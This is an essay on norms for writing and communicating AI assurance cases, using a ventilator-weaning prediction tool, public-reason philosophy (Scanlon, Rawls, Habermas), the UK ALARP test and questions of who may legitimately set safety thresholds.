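# Norms for writing and communicating assurance cases for AI safety claims

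## What an assurance case is and who writes and reads it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers write assurance cases about security, reliability and other properties, but the best-known kind is the safety case, whose conclusion is that a system is acceptably safe. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, take their definition from a UK military standard, which requires the argument to justify safety "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The restriction matters because nobody can show that a machine is safe everywhere and for every use. For example, an alarm that is safe on a staffed ward may be dangerous in a patient's home.

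An assurance case is a piece of communication as well as engineering, because it is addressed to someone. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) defines the practice as a process of assuring another party that the available evidence warrants a claim about a system.

### The parts of a case

The vocabulary for analysing such an argument comes largely from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) describes his influence on safety engineers. Toulmin thought the logician's division into premises and conclusion was too coarse for the arguments people have in practice, and he looked to the law courts for a better model. In his model, a speaker makes a claim and offers data for it. If a listener asks why the data support the claim, the speaker needs a warrant, a statement that explains why they do. Most warrants have exceptions, so the speaker may add a qualifier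 such as "probably" and should be ready to name the conditions of rebuttal, the circumstances in which the step from data to claim fails.

Safety engineers kept most of Toulmin's model and renamed parts of it. His data are now called evidence, such as test results, fault analyses and records of design work. The conclusion of the whole case is called the top-level claim. A single piece of evidence is nearly always too little to support it, so the author breaks it into subclaims, and breaks those down again, until each one rests on evidence a reader can inspect. A statement of context specifies where and for whom the claims hold. Conditions of rebuttal are now called defeaters, which are reasons or findings that would undermine a claim, a warrant or a piece of evidence.

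Many authors draw an assurance case as a diagram, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a widely used language for doing so. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), GSN came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, and Toulmin's work heavily influenced its early development. In GSN, a rectangle holds a claim (a "goal"), a circle refers to an item of evidence (a "solution"), and a parallelogram gives the reasoning that links a claim to its subclaims (a "strategy"). Other symbols mark context, assumptions and justifications. Solid arrowheads show support, and hollow ones show context.

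GSN has no specific symbol for the warrant, the reason the evidence supports a claim. Strategies and justifications express part of it, but an author may omit both and draw an arrow straight from a claim to a piece of evidence. A diagram can therefore look complete, with every box connected, even though nobody has written down the warrant.

### A case for a breathing-tube tool

A patient in intensive care who cannot breathe unaided has a tube in the windpipe, connected to a ventilator. A clinician must decide when to take the tube out, which doctors call extubation. Jia, Kaul and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the harms of bad timing. A patient who keeps the tube too long risks airway injury, delirium and pneumonia. If it comes out too soon, breathing may fail again and staff have to put the tube back,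 usually within two or three days. Studies they cite report such failures in up to 25% of patients, and death rates can rise whether the tube comes out too late or too soon.

Jia and colleagues trained a neural network on records from a Boston hospital. Every hour, the network uses 25 facts about a patient, including heart rate, sedation level and ventilator settings, to predict whether the patient is ready to have the breathing tube removed. On 231 admissions held back for testing, it reached an AUC-ROC of 0.94. This was a research result, not a safety case, but Kaas and Habli (Habli worked on both papers) use the tool as their example, and a safety case for it is easy to sketch.

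The top-level claim could be that the tool is acceptably safe for advising clinicians at one named hospital on when an adult patient is ready to come off the ventilator. The context would include trained staff, a clinician who makes the final decision, and a hospital rule that no tube comes out until the patient has passed a breathing trial, half an hour or more with little or no help from the machine. Under the top-level claim the author might put four subclaims:

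- the tool seldom marks a patient as ready who is not;
- it does not leave patients who are ready waiting on the ventilator;
- clinicians notice its mistakes and override them;
- it works as well on this hospital's patients as on the patients in the test.

The 0.94 would be evidence for the first of these. A defeater might be finding that staff have begun to skip the breathing trial because they are short of time.

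AUC-ROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the model correctly ranks two randomly chosen hourly records, one of a patient who was ready and one of a patient who was not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1, so 0.94 is a high score for ranking.

But a clinician looks at one patient and sees "ready" or "not ready". That answer depends on a cut-off, which the AUC-ROC does not reflect because it measures how well the model ranks pairs of patients. At the cut-off that Jia and colleagues used, the model's precision was 82%, meaning that 82 of every 100 positive predictions were correct. If "positive" means "ready", as their wording suggests, nearly one "ready" in five was wrong. A random forest, a simpler method that they also tried, had a much lower AUC-ROC (0.77) but better precision (90%), so which model looks better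 depends on the score used.

The choice of patients leaves a more serious gap. Before dividing the data into training and test sets, the team removed 249 patients whose extubation had failed, about one in eleven of those with usable records. They had already removed 1,521 admissions that did not end in a successful discharge. Leaving out the failures is sensible for training, because the model could learn bad timing from their records. But it nearly invalidates a safety argument, because the harm at issue is removing the tube too soon, and the test included no patient whose extubation had failed.

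Extubation success seems harder to predict. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Classifier Using Chest Radiographs* reports an AUC of 0.66 for a model that predicted it from X-rays in a study of 2,288 patients. The inputs and patients differ, so the size of the gap between 0.66 and 0.94 isn't very meaningful. But the two numbers measure performance on different tasks, and the safety claim depends mostly on how well a model predicts success.

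The sketch lacks a warrant, perhaps that a tool that ranks patients this well will seldom lead a clinician to take a tube out too soon. Once written down, this warrant is open to obvious objections, because it doesn't specify the cut-off, the patients it covers, or the check made before the tube comes out. Kaas and Habli observe that two developers on the same project may not need the number explained, whereas a clinician needs to know what the score is and how it relates to safe operation. They are discussing explanation to outsiders, but the missing patients suggest that the developers need the warrant too, since writing it out is how they would discover that it does not hold.

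Engineers can often check conventional software against a specification. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) identifies the lack of a clear, pre-defined specification as one reason established assurance methods don't suit machine learning well. An assurance case for a machine learning system therefore has to rely more on warrants, which are the reasons why the evidence supports the claims.

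### Why the conclusion stays open to defeat

Suppose the developer repairs all this, runs a new trial that includes failed extubations and writes a good warrant. The conclusion could still be false, and Kaas and Habli explain why. They treat "this tool is acceptably safe" as a descriptive claim that the tool stays within a limit on wrong "ready" predictions. Someone has already made the value judgement about where to set that limit, and who may set it is a question of legitimacy. Kaas and Habli also treat the statement as a claim to knowledge, which requires that the belief be true and come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, such as reading and understanding the test results. This knowledge is fallible, because a person can have good grounds for the belief and still be wrong.

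A safety case is an informal argument, whose warrants allow exceptions. Unlike in a formal proof, where true premises and valid steps guarantee the conclusion, a new fact can overturn the conclusion even if nobody reasoned badly. For example, a claim that an AI tool is safe in one hospital may not hold in a different hospital, or if untrained staff use the tool.

Kaas and Habli add reasons specific to AI. A model may learn to do something other than what its developers intended. The inner layers of a neural network are hard to interpret, even for the people who built it. Developers can also copy a system into places its training data never represented. Kaas and Habli imagine a tool trained on patients in London that misclassifies patients in Tokyo. The conclusion still rests almost entirely on the point about informal argument, which applies to a bridge or a lift as much as to a neural network.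 AI adds more defeaters, many of them hard to foresee.

Assurance 2.0, a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, seeks "indefeasible confidence" in a system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), in which an outside team applies the method to a published AI safety case, explains that the phrase means no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Someone may still raise a doubt later that no one has thought of yet, so even this confidence is open to revision.

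On Kaas and Habli's account, readers know that a tool is safe only if they reached that belief through a reliable process. A clinician who accepts the tool because 0.94 sounds high has not done so, and therefore does not know that it is safe, even if it is. Whether readers gain this knowledge depends partly on how the author wrote the case.

### The people on either side of the document

Developers usually write the assurance case. They hold most of the evidence and have the most to gain from a favourable conclusion, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as reasons to bring in outside reviewers. But developers also have good reasons to want an honest case, because they have to decide whether to release the system. Burr and Leslie note that scrutiny of a written case exposes gaps in the evidence and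 gives the organisation a chance to address them.

An independent reviewer reads to find defeaters, and needs much more than the argument itself. The outside team that examined DeepMind's case wanted to know which decision the case supported, what exactly counted as the system, where people would use it and how long the conclusion would hold. The review took six people about a day a week each for three months, which is more time than any clinician has to read a case.

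Regulators read the case to decide whether to approve a system, on behalf of people who mostly will never open it. The user of the breathing-tube tool is a clinician, who must decide whether to act on a prediction about one patient and may have to answer for the result in law. The affected person is the patient. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "prediction-recipient" for people who do not operate the system but are affected by its predictions. A patient may want to understand enough to consent or, if something goes wrong, to have grounds to challenge what happened. The paper discusses explanations of AI predictions, and also lists insurers, courts and accident investigators as audiences, but all these people could have the same reasons for reading a safety case.

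A single text is unlikely to suit every reader. *Annexe 5*, guidance on assurance cases from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests giving a summary to the person affected by a decision and a more detailed version to experts and auditors, while showing commercially sensitive evidence only to a limited group. This is practical, but the affected person has to rely on someone else to confirm that the summary matches the full case.

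### From nuclear power to AI

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. According to Habli and colleagues, regulators were moving from prescribing how to build things to setting goals and leaving operators to show how they had met them, because detailed rules tend to lag behind a changing industry. Later disasters led other sectors to adopt the practice: the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. For aviation, the ICO lists Civil Aviation Authority guidance from 2006 on safety cases for aerodromes and air traffic services.

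The first safety cases for AI covered narrow tools with a known job, such as detecting pedestrians. Interest in cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, rose sharply in 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, report that the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda that year, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. They think these newer cases have lost much of the older industries' practice. In those industries, work on the case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, whereas much of the frontier AI work starts once a model exists and consists of arguing that tests have found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development,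 and that testing is one part of development.

The older practice has its own failures. Habli and colleagues cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted the risk of safety cases becoming a bureaucratic paper exercise. They also concede that industries have adopted the method because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

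### Truth, support and presentation

A reader can ask whether a safety case's claim is true and, separately, whether the argument supports it. For the breathing-tube tool, the truth of the claim depends on what happens to patients, however well the case is written. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so the tool may well be safe even though the 0.94 figure does not show it. Drawing the argument in GSN settles neither question, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states explicitly that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true.

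A developer can have a safe tool and a sound argument for its safety, and still write or present the assurance case badly. Suppose the developer gives the regulator the follow-up trial on which the argument depends, but gives clinicians only the figure 0.94 and an assurance that experts have looked into it. Nobody has told the clinicians anything false, yet they have a complaint, which norms for writing and communicating assurance cases are meant to explain because statistics and logic alone cannot. Kaas and Habli base their norms on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative talk: give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. By the first maxim, the clinicians were told too little. An explanation of why the developer owes them more could appeal to wider values such as legitimacy, impartiality,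 consistency and respect for the audience.

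## The argument that an assurance case owes people reasons they could accept

The clinicians who receive only the figure 0.94 could complain that nobody gave them a reason to rely on the tool. Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024) argue in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* that whoever presents an assurance case should give reasons that other people could accept, which would explain the complaint. The argument is about two pages long and appears near the end of their report, under the title "The Case for Public Reason". Public reason, or public justification, means giving people reasons that rest on principles they could accept.

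### Bias and open criticism

Burr and colleagues begin with the problem of bias. They quote guidance from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, which admits that assurance cases, unlike court hearings, rarely contain arguments both for and against a claim. The author typically argues only that "System A is safe". The Working Group suggests looking for hazards, seeking disagreement and discussing counter-evidence. Burr and colleagues approve, but they also want outsiders to criticise the case in what they call "the court of public reason".

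This extends Burr and Leslie's answer to the charge of "ethics-washing", which means selecting evidence to make a project look more ethical than it is. They answered that scrutiny exposes the gaps in a case. Burr and colleagues accept that privacy, intellectual property and the risk of people gaming a system limit how much a team can show.

Their example of a choice that needs defending is which measure of fairness to use. Researchers have proposed many statistical measures, and a system often cannot satisfy them all. Suppose the breathing-tube tool serves two groups of 100 patients. In group A, 50 patients are ready to come off the ventilator, and in group B only 20 are. In both groups the tool marks 80% of the ready patients as ready, and wrongly marks 20% of the others as ready. By that measure it treats the groups equally. But a "ready" is correct 40 times out of 50 in group A and only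 16 times out of 32 in group B. As long as the groups differ in this way and the tool sometimes marks an unready patient as ready, the developer can equalise the error rates or the reliability of a "ready", but not both. Software can display the options, but someone has to choose one and explain the choice.

Burr and colleagues concede that the claims in most assurance cases "will fall far short" of their ideal. Their report contains an example, a partial case for a tool that measures scarring in heart scans. One of its claims is that the tool does not discriminate between patient groups. The main evidence is that 42% of the patients in the input data were women, and the team say they still need to check accuracy for other groups, such as elderly people. Even so, Burr and colleagues think authors can strive for the values behind the ideal, which they list as legitimacy, impartiality, consistency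 and mutual respect.

### The argument step by step

The reasoning is brief and informal. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To present an assurance case is to give and defend reasons that one expects other people to accept.
2. If a team cannot give such reasons, this may be a sign that its choice is not defensible.
3. The reasons ought to rest on principles that would be acceptable to rational agents engaged in public justification.
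4. Therefore shared communicative values, such as the four above, should govern how people produce and communicate assurance cases.

"Expect" has two meanings here. A company can expect customers to accept its reasons, meaning that it predicts they will, perhaps because its marketing is good. A teacher who expects pupils to be on time is making a demand she thinks is justified. The argument works only with the second meaning, because correctly predicting that people will accept a reason doesn't justify anything.

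Many safety cases never reach the public. An engineer writes the document, an assessor at the regulator reads it, and both understand technical measures such as AUC-ROC. These specialists could therefore seem to be the only people who need to accept the reasons.

The best reply is that the assessor reads the case on behalf of patients, who bear the risk. Suppose the assessor approved the tool on the principle that a hospital may trade patients' safety for a shorter waiting list. Patients could rightly reject that principle, so the approval would wrong them whether or not they saw the document. Patients are therefore entitled to a case based on principles they could accept, but this alone doesn't give them a right to read it. Burr and colleagues have to support that right with their point about bias, that open criticism exposes weak arguments. Nuclear power offers some evidence that writing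 only for the assessor works badly. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) describes the sector's safety cases as excessively detailed compliance tools, and calls for short, practical ones that operators own and understand.

People also reject good arguments out of ignorance. A patient may refuse the breathing-tube tool because of a false rumour, and that refusal isn't evidence of a problem with the tool. Burr and colleagues partly allow for this, since they say only that a lack of acceptable reasons "may be a good sign" of a problem. A fuller reply is that the standard concerns what people could accept if they had the facts and reasoned well. It can't be what they accept today, because people accept bad arguments too.

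If only informed acceptance counts, a developer can abuse this reply by dismissing every critic as uninformed. A careful developer would check whether each objection rests on a factual mistake. The developer can correct a patient who wrongly believes that the tool pulls tubes out by itself, but has to defend the error rate to a patient who understands it and finds it too high.

Some objectors also know more than the author. A nurse may reject the case because she has watched colleagues skip the breathing trial, a defeater the developer could not have found in the test data. *Norms of Public Argumentation and the Ideals of Correctness and Participation* (Zenker, van Laar and colleagues, 2023) surveys scholarship on argument and reports that wider participation leads to better decisions when the information a group needs is scattered among its members, but can lead to worse ones when participants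 lack competence or share a bias. A developer therefore has to look into a rejection to know whether it counts against the case.

A more serious objection is that safety doesn't depend on anyone's acceptance. The tool marks a certain share of unready patients as ready, and agreement among patients, clinicians and regulators can't change that share. Zenker and colleagues distinguish substantive standards for a conclusion, such as truth or welfare, which are independent of the discussion, from procedural standards, which concern how people reached the conclusion, for example whether everyone concerned had a say. Safety appears to need a substantive standard, but public justification looks procedural.

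The objection succeeds against the argument as Burr and colleagues word it, because they treat all the reasons in a case alike. A narrower version survives if, like Kaas and Habli, one separates the error rate from the limit set on it. Trial results can show that the tool wrongly marks 2% of unready patients as ready, but the developer owes anyone who bears the risk a reason for thinking that 2% is low enough. How sure the developer must be about the 2% is also partly a value judgement, since requiring stricter proof protects patients from a bad tool but delays their access to a good one. The fairness example fits the narrower version well, because the choice between the two measures is open to agreement in a way that the arithmetic is not.

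Burr and colleagues offer legitimacy, impartiality, consistency and respect as examples of values, but do not derive them. All four can be derived from the idea that reasons have to be acceptable to the people who bear a risk. Those people have a stake in who set the limit on that risk, which is a question of legitimacy. Evidence that the author picked because it favours the developer gives other people little reason to believe the claim, so the author should be impartial. If "safe" means one thing to the regulator and another to the clinician, they have not accepted the same claim, so the author should be consistent. Giving someone a reason, instead of an instruction or a slogan, treats that person as able to weigh it, which is a form of respect.

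These derivations are reasonable, but they don't show that the list is complete. Honesty is the obvious omission, since nobody can meaningfully accept a reason if the author has lied about it. The derivations also don't rank the values, so they don't help an author when, for example, a summary simple enough for patients has to leave out some of the evidence against the claim.

### Three philosophers and three kinds of advice

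For the claim about acceptable principles, Burr and colleagues cite only T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*. But the phrase "public reason" is mainly associated with John Rawls, and the call for open criticism sounds more like Jürgen Habermas. All three philosophers thought that moral or political principles must be justifiable to the people who live under them, though they would give different advice to someone writing a safety case.

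Suppose the breathing-tube tool gets most patients off the ventilator sooner, but is wrong more often than doctors are about patients with a rare muscle disease. The developer wants to release it with a warning.

In Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. He asks what people could reasonably reject, rather than what they could accept, because a self-sacrificing person might accept a heavy burden that it would be reasonable to refuse. This matters in hospitals, where many patients defer to their doctors, so a patient's agreement to a risk may not show that the risk was fair. Scanlon also compares people's complaints one at a time, so small benefits to many people cannot be added together to outweigh a grave harm to one.

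An author who follows him should therefore find the patient with the most serious complaint, probably someone with the muscle disease, and compare her complaint with that of a single patient who would stay on the ventilator too long without the tool. Telling her that the hospital will save thousands of bed-days does not answer her complaint. But the author can do all of this without consulting anyone.

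In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls discusses the reasons citizens owe each other when they decide constitutional questions and matters of basic justice. He thought that judges, officials and candidates should argue from political values that others could reasonably endorse as free and equal citizens, rather than from a religion or a complete philosophy of life. On matters of fact, they should rely on common sense and uncontroversial science. Read strictly, this standard does not cover a company's safety case, and it probably doesn't cover a regulator's decision about one medical device.

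If the author borrows the idea anyway, the advice is mostly about which premises to leave out. The author can keep the saved bed-days, because public health is a value that citizens share, but must still treat the patients with the muscle disease as equals. The author should leave out a contested theory of how the disease affects breathing, and any claim that a company must build advanced AI because it is humanity's destiny.

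Habermas would require more than either exercise. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he calls a norm valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. Anyone able to take part in that discourse may do so, question any claim, raise new ones and express their needs, and nobody may put pressure on them. He also insists on real discussions, because one person imagining what others would say tends to miss things. So the developer should talk to patients who have the disease, answer them, and be willing to change the plan. Patients might say, for example, that a warning is useless because staff on a busy ward won't read it.

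Rawls, Scanlon and Habermas also differ on how an author should answer objections that the author doesn't share. A patients' group might oppose the tool on religious grounds, believing that no machine should have a part in decisions about life and death. An author who follows Rawls can reply in terms of consent and safety without addressing the theology. An author who follows Scanlon would look for a reason that anyone in the patients' position might have, such as wanting a human to be responsible for the decision. Habermas would expect the author to hear the objection as the group puts it. In later work he accepted religious arguments in informal public debate, but he wanted people to translate them into generally accessible language before courts or ministries relied on them.

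Burr and colleagues don't choose among these views, and their wording doesn't quite fit the one they cite. They write of "rational agents", but Scanlon deliberately preferred "reasonable", because people who are rational in the sense of serving their own aims can reject anything that disadvantages them. More seriously, a developer could fully satisfy Scanlon's account without showing the case to anyone outside the company. Burr and colleagues want outsiders to criticise assurance cases, so they need a view closer to Habermas's. Burr and Leslie already defend such a view when they call participation necessary for moral legitimacy.

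### ALARP as a principle everyone should accept

Burr and colleagues use ALARP, the UK rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", to show that people can share a principle while disagreeing about details. They say all reasonable people should accept the rule. Their source is a guide for new staff at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the ALARP test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may refuse a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure fails as soon as its cost exceeds its benefit. Under ALARP, the presumption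 is in favour of the measure, so the owner may have to adopt it even when its cost exceeds its benefit.

In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

In some ways ALARP is a good model of public justification. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, reduces the test to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't it do so? The operator has to answer with reasons, and some reasons don't count. HSE does not accept a company's inability to afford a measure as a reason for not taking it. This is sensible, because a worker has no reason to accept a greater risk just because her employer is poor.

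In most ALARP decisions, inspectors compare what the company does with established good practice and don't need to weigh costs. HSE settles what counts as good practice in discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. If a new technology has no established good practice, the company has to weigh the risk against the cost from first principles. Developers of AI systems will often have to do this weighing, which is the part of ALARP that people find hardest to agree on.

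### A measure that costs five times its benefit

The owner of a hypothetical plant could install a safety system for £1 million. Over the plant's life, the system would prevent 0.1 expected deaths, or about one death across ten such plants. If the owner values each death prevented at £2 million, the benefit is 0.1 × £2 million, or £200,000, which is a fifth of the cost.

Whether a ratio of five is grossly disproportionate depends on the largest ratio one is prepared to tolerate, which HSE calls the disproportion factor. HSE has no formula for this factor, only rules of thumb, and says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what should determine it. HSE's nuclear division starts from figures HSE gave the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis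 (CBA) checklist* adds that a death from cancer counts double, which would raise the benefit to £400,000 and halve the ratio.

| Who bears the risk | Disproportion factor | Accidental deaths (ratio 5) | Deaths from cancer (ratio 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | up to 3 | may refuse | must install |
| Public, low risk | 2 | may refuse | may refuse |
| Public, high risk | 10 | must install | must install |

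So the same £1 million and 0.1 deaths lead to different decisions. The value placed on a death matters less here. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Using that value lowers the first ratio from 5 to about 4.4 and changes none of the decisions.

Even "may refuse" is uncertain, because according to the checklist some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more. Unless the owner has used the most cautious values, exceeding the disproportion factor by less than that margin is not a compelling reason to refuse. For workers, 5 is only about 1.7 times the disproportion factor of 3. An owner whose estimates are that rough has not shown that the measure is unreasonable, so the presumption in favour of installing it stands.

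HSE varies the factor because it thinks a company should spend more on reducing a risk the greater that risk is. A total of 0.1 expected deaths could mean one worker with a one-in-ten chance of dying, or a million residents who each have a one-in-ten-million chance, and the benefit is £200,000 either way. Scanlon compares complaints one person at a time, which explains why the worker has the stronger claim. A higher factor for higher individual risks partly reflects this. But HSE also gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, because society is more averse to one accident with ten deaths than to ten accidents with one death each. This extra weight is harder to justify to someone who would be the only person killed in an accident.

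### Reasonable people who reject the test

Some well-informed people reject the gross disproportion test altogether, not just the size of the factor. The lawyer Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a 2011 Supreme Court judgment, *Baker v Quantum*, which calls the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In November 2025 the UK's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended replacing it with a test of what is proportionate, taking the level of risk into account. Nail's firm had lobbied for almost exactly this wording, so he is not neutral, but the Taskforce did adopt it.

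If "proportionate" meant only that the benefit must be at least as large as the cost, the factor would be 1 and the owner could refuse the safety system in every row of the table. The Taskforce's wording doesn't fix the factor at 1, because a test that takes account of the level of risk could still require a higher factor where the risk is high.

Other regulators still use the older test. ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), guidance from the rail regulator, applies gross disproportion but gives no number for it. The UK government accepted the Taskforce's recommendations in principle, and in March 2026 it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry and to finalise any changes by the end of the year. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports an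 assessment that only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations had seen significant progress by the end of September, and that some definitions of risk were more than 90 days late.

Burr and colleagues are therefore right about ALARP only in a loose sense. Nearly everyone can accept that a company should reduce a risk unless the effort is out of proportion to the result, but this settles only easy cases such as the bruised knees and the explosion. To settle the £1 million case, ALARP needs a number, and judges, regulators and ministers who know the subject well disagree about the number and the test behind it. HSE notes that some regulations implement European directives with a different standard, so ALARP has not been the only rule even within Britain.

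The four communicative values probably face the same difficulty, since people who agree that a case should be impartial may still disagree about what that requires of its author. For ALARP, HSE's checklist requires the company to justify the disproportion factor it has used, a modest remedy that would suit AI developers too. The plant's owner could write that the safety system costs five times its benefit, that the company's limit is three because the people at risk are workers, and that the estimates may be wrong by a factor of two. A worker who reads this may still reject the limit, but she can see the reasoning behind it and argue for a different one.

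## Legitimacy and who may decide what is safe enough

A worker can follow her employer's arithmetic, agree that the limit is three, and still ask why the employer gets to choose it. She is asking about legitimacy. A decision or threshold is legitimate if the right people set it through a fair procedure.

People also use "legitimacy" more loosely, so it helps to distinguish three senses. Legal authority means that the law gives someone the power to decide. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Social licence means that the people affected go along with a decision. A justified claim to acceptance, the only sense that matches the definition above, means that they have good reason to go along with it because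 the right people made it fairly.

A threshold can have any of these without the others. Suppose a regulator with full legal powers sets the permitted error rate for the breathing-tube tool after hearing only from the manufacturer. Patients do not object because nobody has told them the limit exists. The limit then has legal authority and a sort of social licence, but a poor claim to acceptance. A survey showing that 90% of patients trust the hospital would not improve that claim, because it provides no evidence about how the regulator chose the limit.

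### The lift cable

Kaas and Habli use a lift to distinguish meeting a requirement (descriptive) from choosing one (normative). Someone says the lift is safe enough because its steel cables are 100 times stronger than the lift and any load require. A critic answers that no lift should count as safe enough unless its cables are 1,000 times stronger than required.

If the loaded lift weighs two tonnes, the cables must hold 200 tonnes by one standard and 2,000 by the other. (Real lift codes require far less, nearer ten times the load.) If an engineer finds that the cables break at 300 tonnes, the lift meets the lower standard and fails the higher one. Further tests on the cables can't show which standard is right.

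With this separation, a reader can see where to direct an objection, since she can accept the engineer's test and reject the margin. The separation also explains how a safety case can omit its most disputable premise, because an author who takes the margin as given may never argue for it.

### Value judgements in weighing the evidence

The argument from inductive risk is an objection to this division. Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that since no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be, he argued, depends on how bad a mistake would be. He thought we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of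 defects.

The same thing happens with the breathing-tube tool. Suppose everyone agrees that it may wrongly mark at most 1% of unready patients as ready, and it makes no such mistake in a trial with 300 unready patients. A tool with an error rate of exactly 1% would make no mistakes in such a trial about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A developer who tolerates a 5% chance of being fooled in this way can report that the tool meets the requirement. One who tolerates only a 1% chance needs 459 patients without a mistake, and must report that the trial has not yet shown that the tool meets it. The two developers have the same data and the same limit but disagree about a claim that was supposed to be purely descriptive.

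Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. This is little help to someone writing an assurance case, who has to assert a top-level claim. Kaas and Habli have a better solution, which is to put the standard of proof into the requirement: at most 1%, with 95% confidence, in a trial of a stated design. They already count a demand for different or additional tests as a normative claim. In a footnote they concede that values affect how people interpret evidence, and that two people may disagree about whether the same evidence is sufficient, but they maintain that the two dimensions can still be separated in thought.

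In practice nobody can write every such judgement into a requirement beforehand. Heather Douglas showed this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) with studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver counted different numbers of tumours, and someone more afraid of missing a carcinogen has reason to count a borderline slide as cancer. A trial of the breathing-tube tool would have borderline patients too, such as one whose tube goes back in after four days because of a new infection. Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence is enough but are not themselves evidence. A developer may accept weaker proof because delay harms patients, but may not conclude that the tool is accurate because it would sell well.

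I find Kaas and Habli's distinction sound, but it doesn't confine the value judgements to one number.

Whoever has the right to set the limit also needs a say in the standard of proof and the rules for doubtful cases. If a panel of patients agrees to a 1% limit and the developer then decides alone how much proof is enough, the developer has taken back part of the decision. Much of this is unsettled for AI products. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) lists as an open research question what counts as sufficient evidence for different decisions, including how to combine test results with uncertainty and stakeholders' values.

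### Being right and being heard

Zenker and colleagues describe correctness and participation as two independent but related sources of legitimacy in public argument. Correctness is their general term for the qualities that make an outcome good, such as truth or fairness. Participation means including anyone affected by a policy or partly responsible for it, in a way that encourages them to voice opinions and concerns.

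Correctness requires an assurance case to have reliable information and sound inferences, which safety case writers already aim for. Participation requires a record of who chose the limit, whom they consulted, when, and what changed as a result. Many cases lack such a record. Burr and Leslie give a sample warrant in which a fairness constraint is legitimate because it was "selected by a representative group of stakeholders and experts" after deliberation. Like any warrant, this one can be defeated, for example if the group was unrepresentative or saw only the options that the team preferred.

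Zenker and colleagues also give participation a subordinate role, as a means to a correct outcome. They discuss a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet that shows when participation makes a correct outcome more likely. If a question has a right answer and each person independently has a 60% chance of finding it, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%. If each person has only a 40% chance, the majority in the larger group is right about 2% of the time.

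Adding untrained people to a vote on whether the tool's error rate is below 1% could easily make the answer worse. But there is no agreed answer to whether 1% is low enough, and so no standard for judging anyone's competence to decide it. Patients have a claim to be heard on that question because they bear the risk, so their participation matters in itself, not only as a way to reach a better decision.

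### The case for participation and its difficulties

Burr and Leslie require participation for both social licence and moral legitimacy. One of their reasons is that developers make contestable choices long before there is anything to test. A team building a model to find children "at risk" cannot measure risk directly, so it might predict which children the authorities will take into care within six months of a visit from child protective services. Families and social workers may object that this measures what the service does rather than the danger a child is in. Burr and Leslie want such people involved while the team is still defining the problem.

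They also expect participants to trust the system more, because they will recognise their own values in the case or at least understand the trade-offs. This prediction about social licence may well be correct, but a friendly consultation that changes nothing could also produce trust. The child-protection example gives a better reason to think that participation makes a decision more justified.

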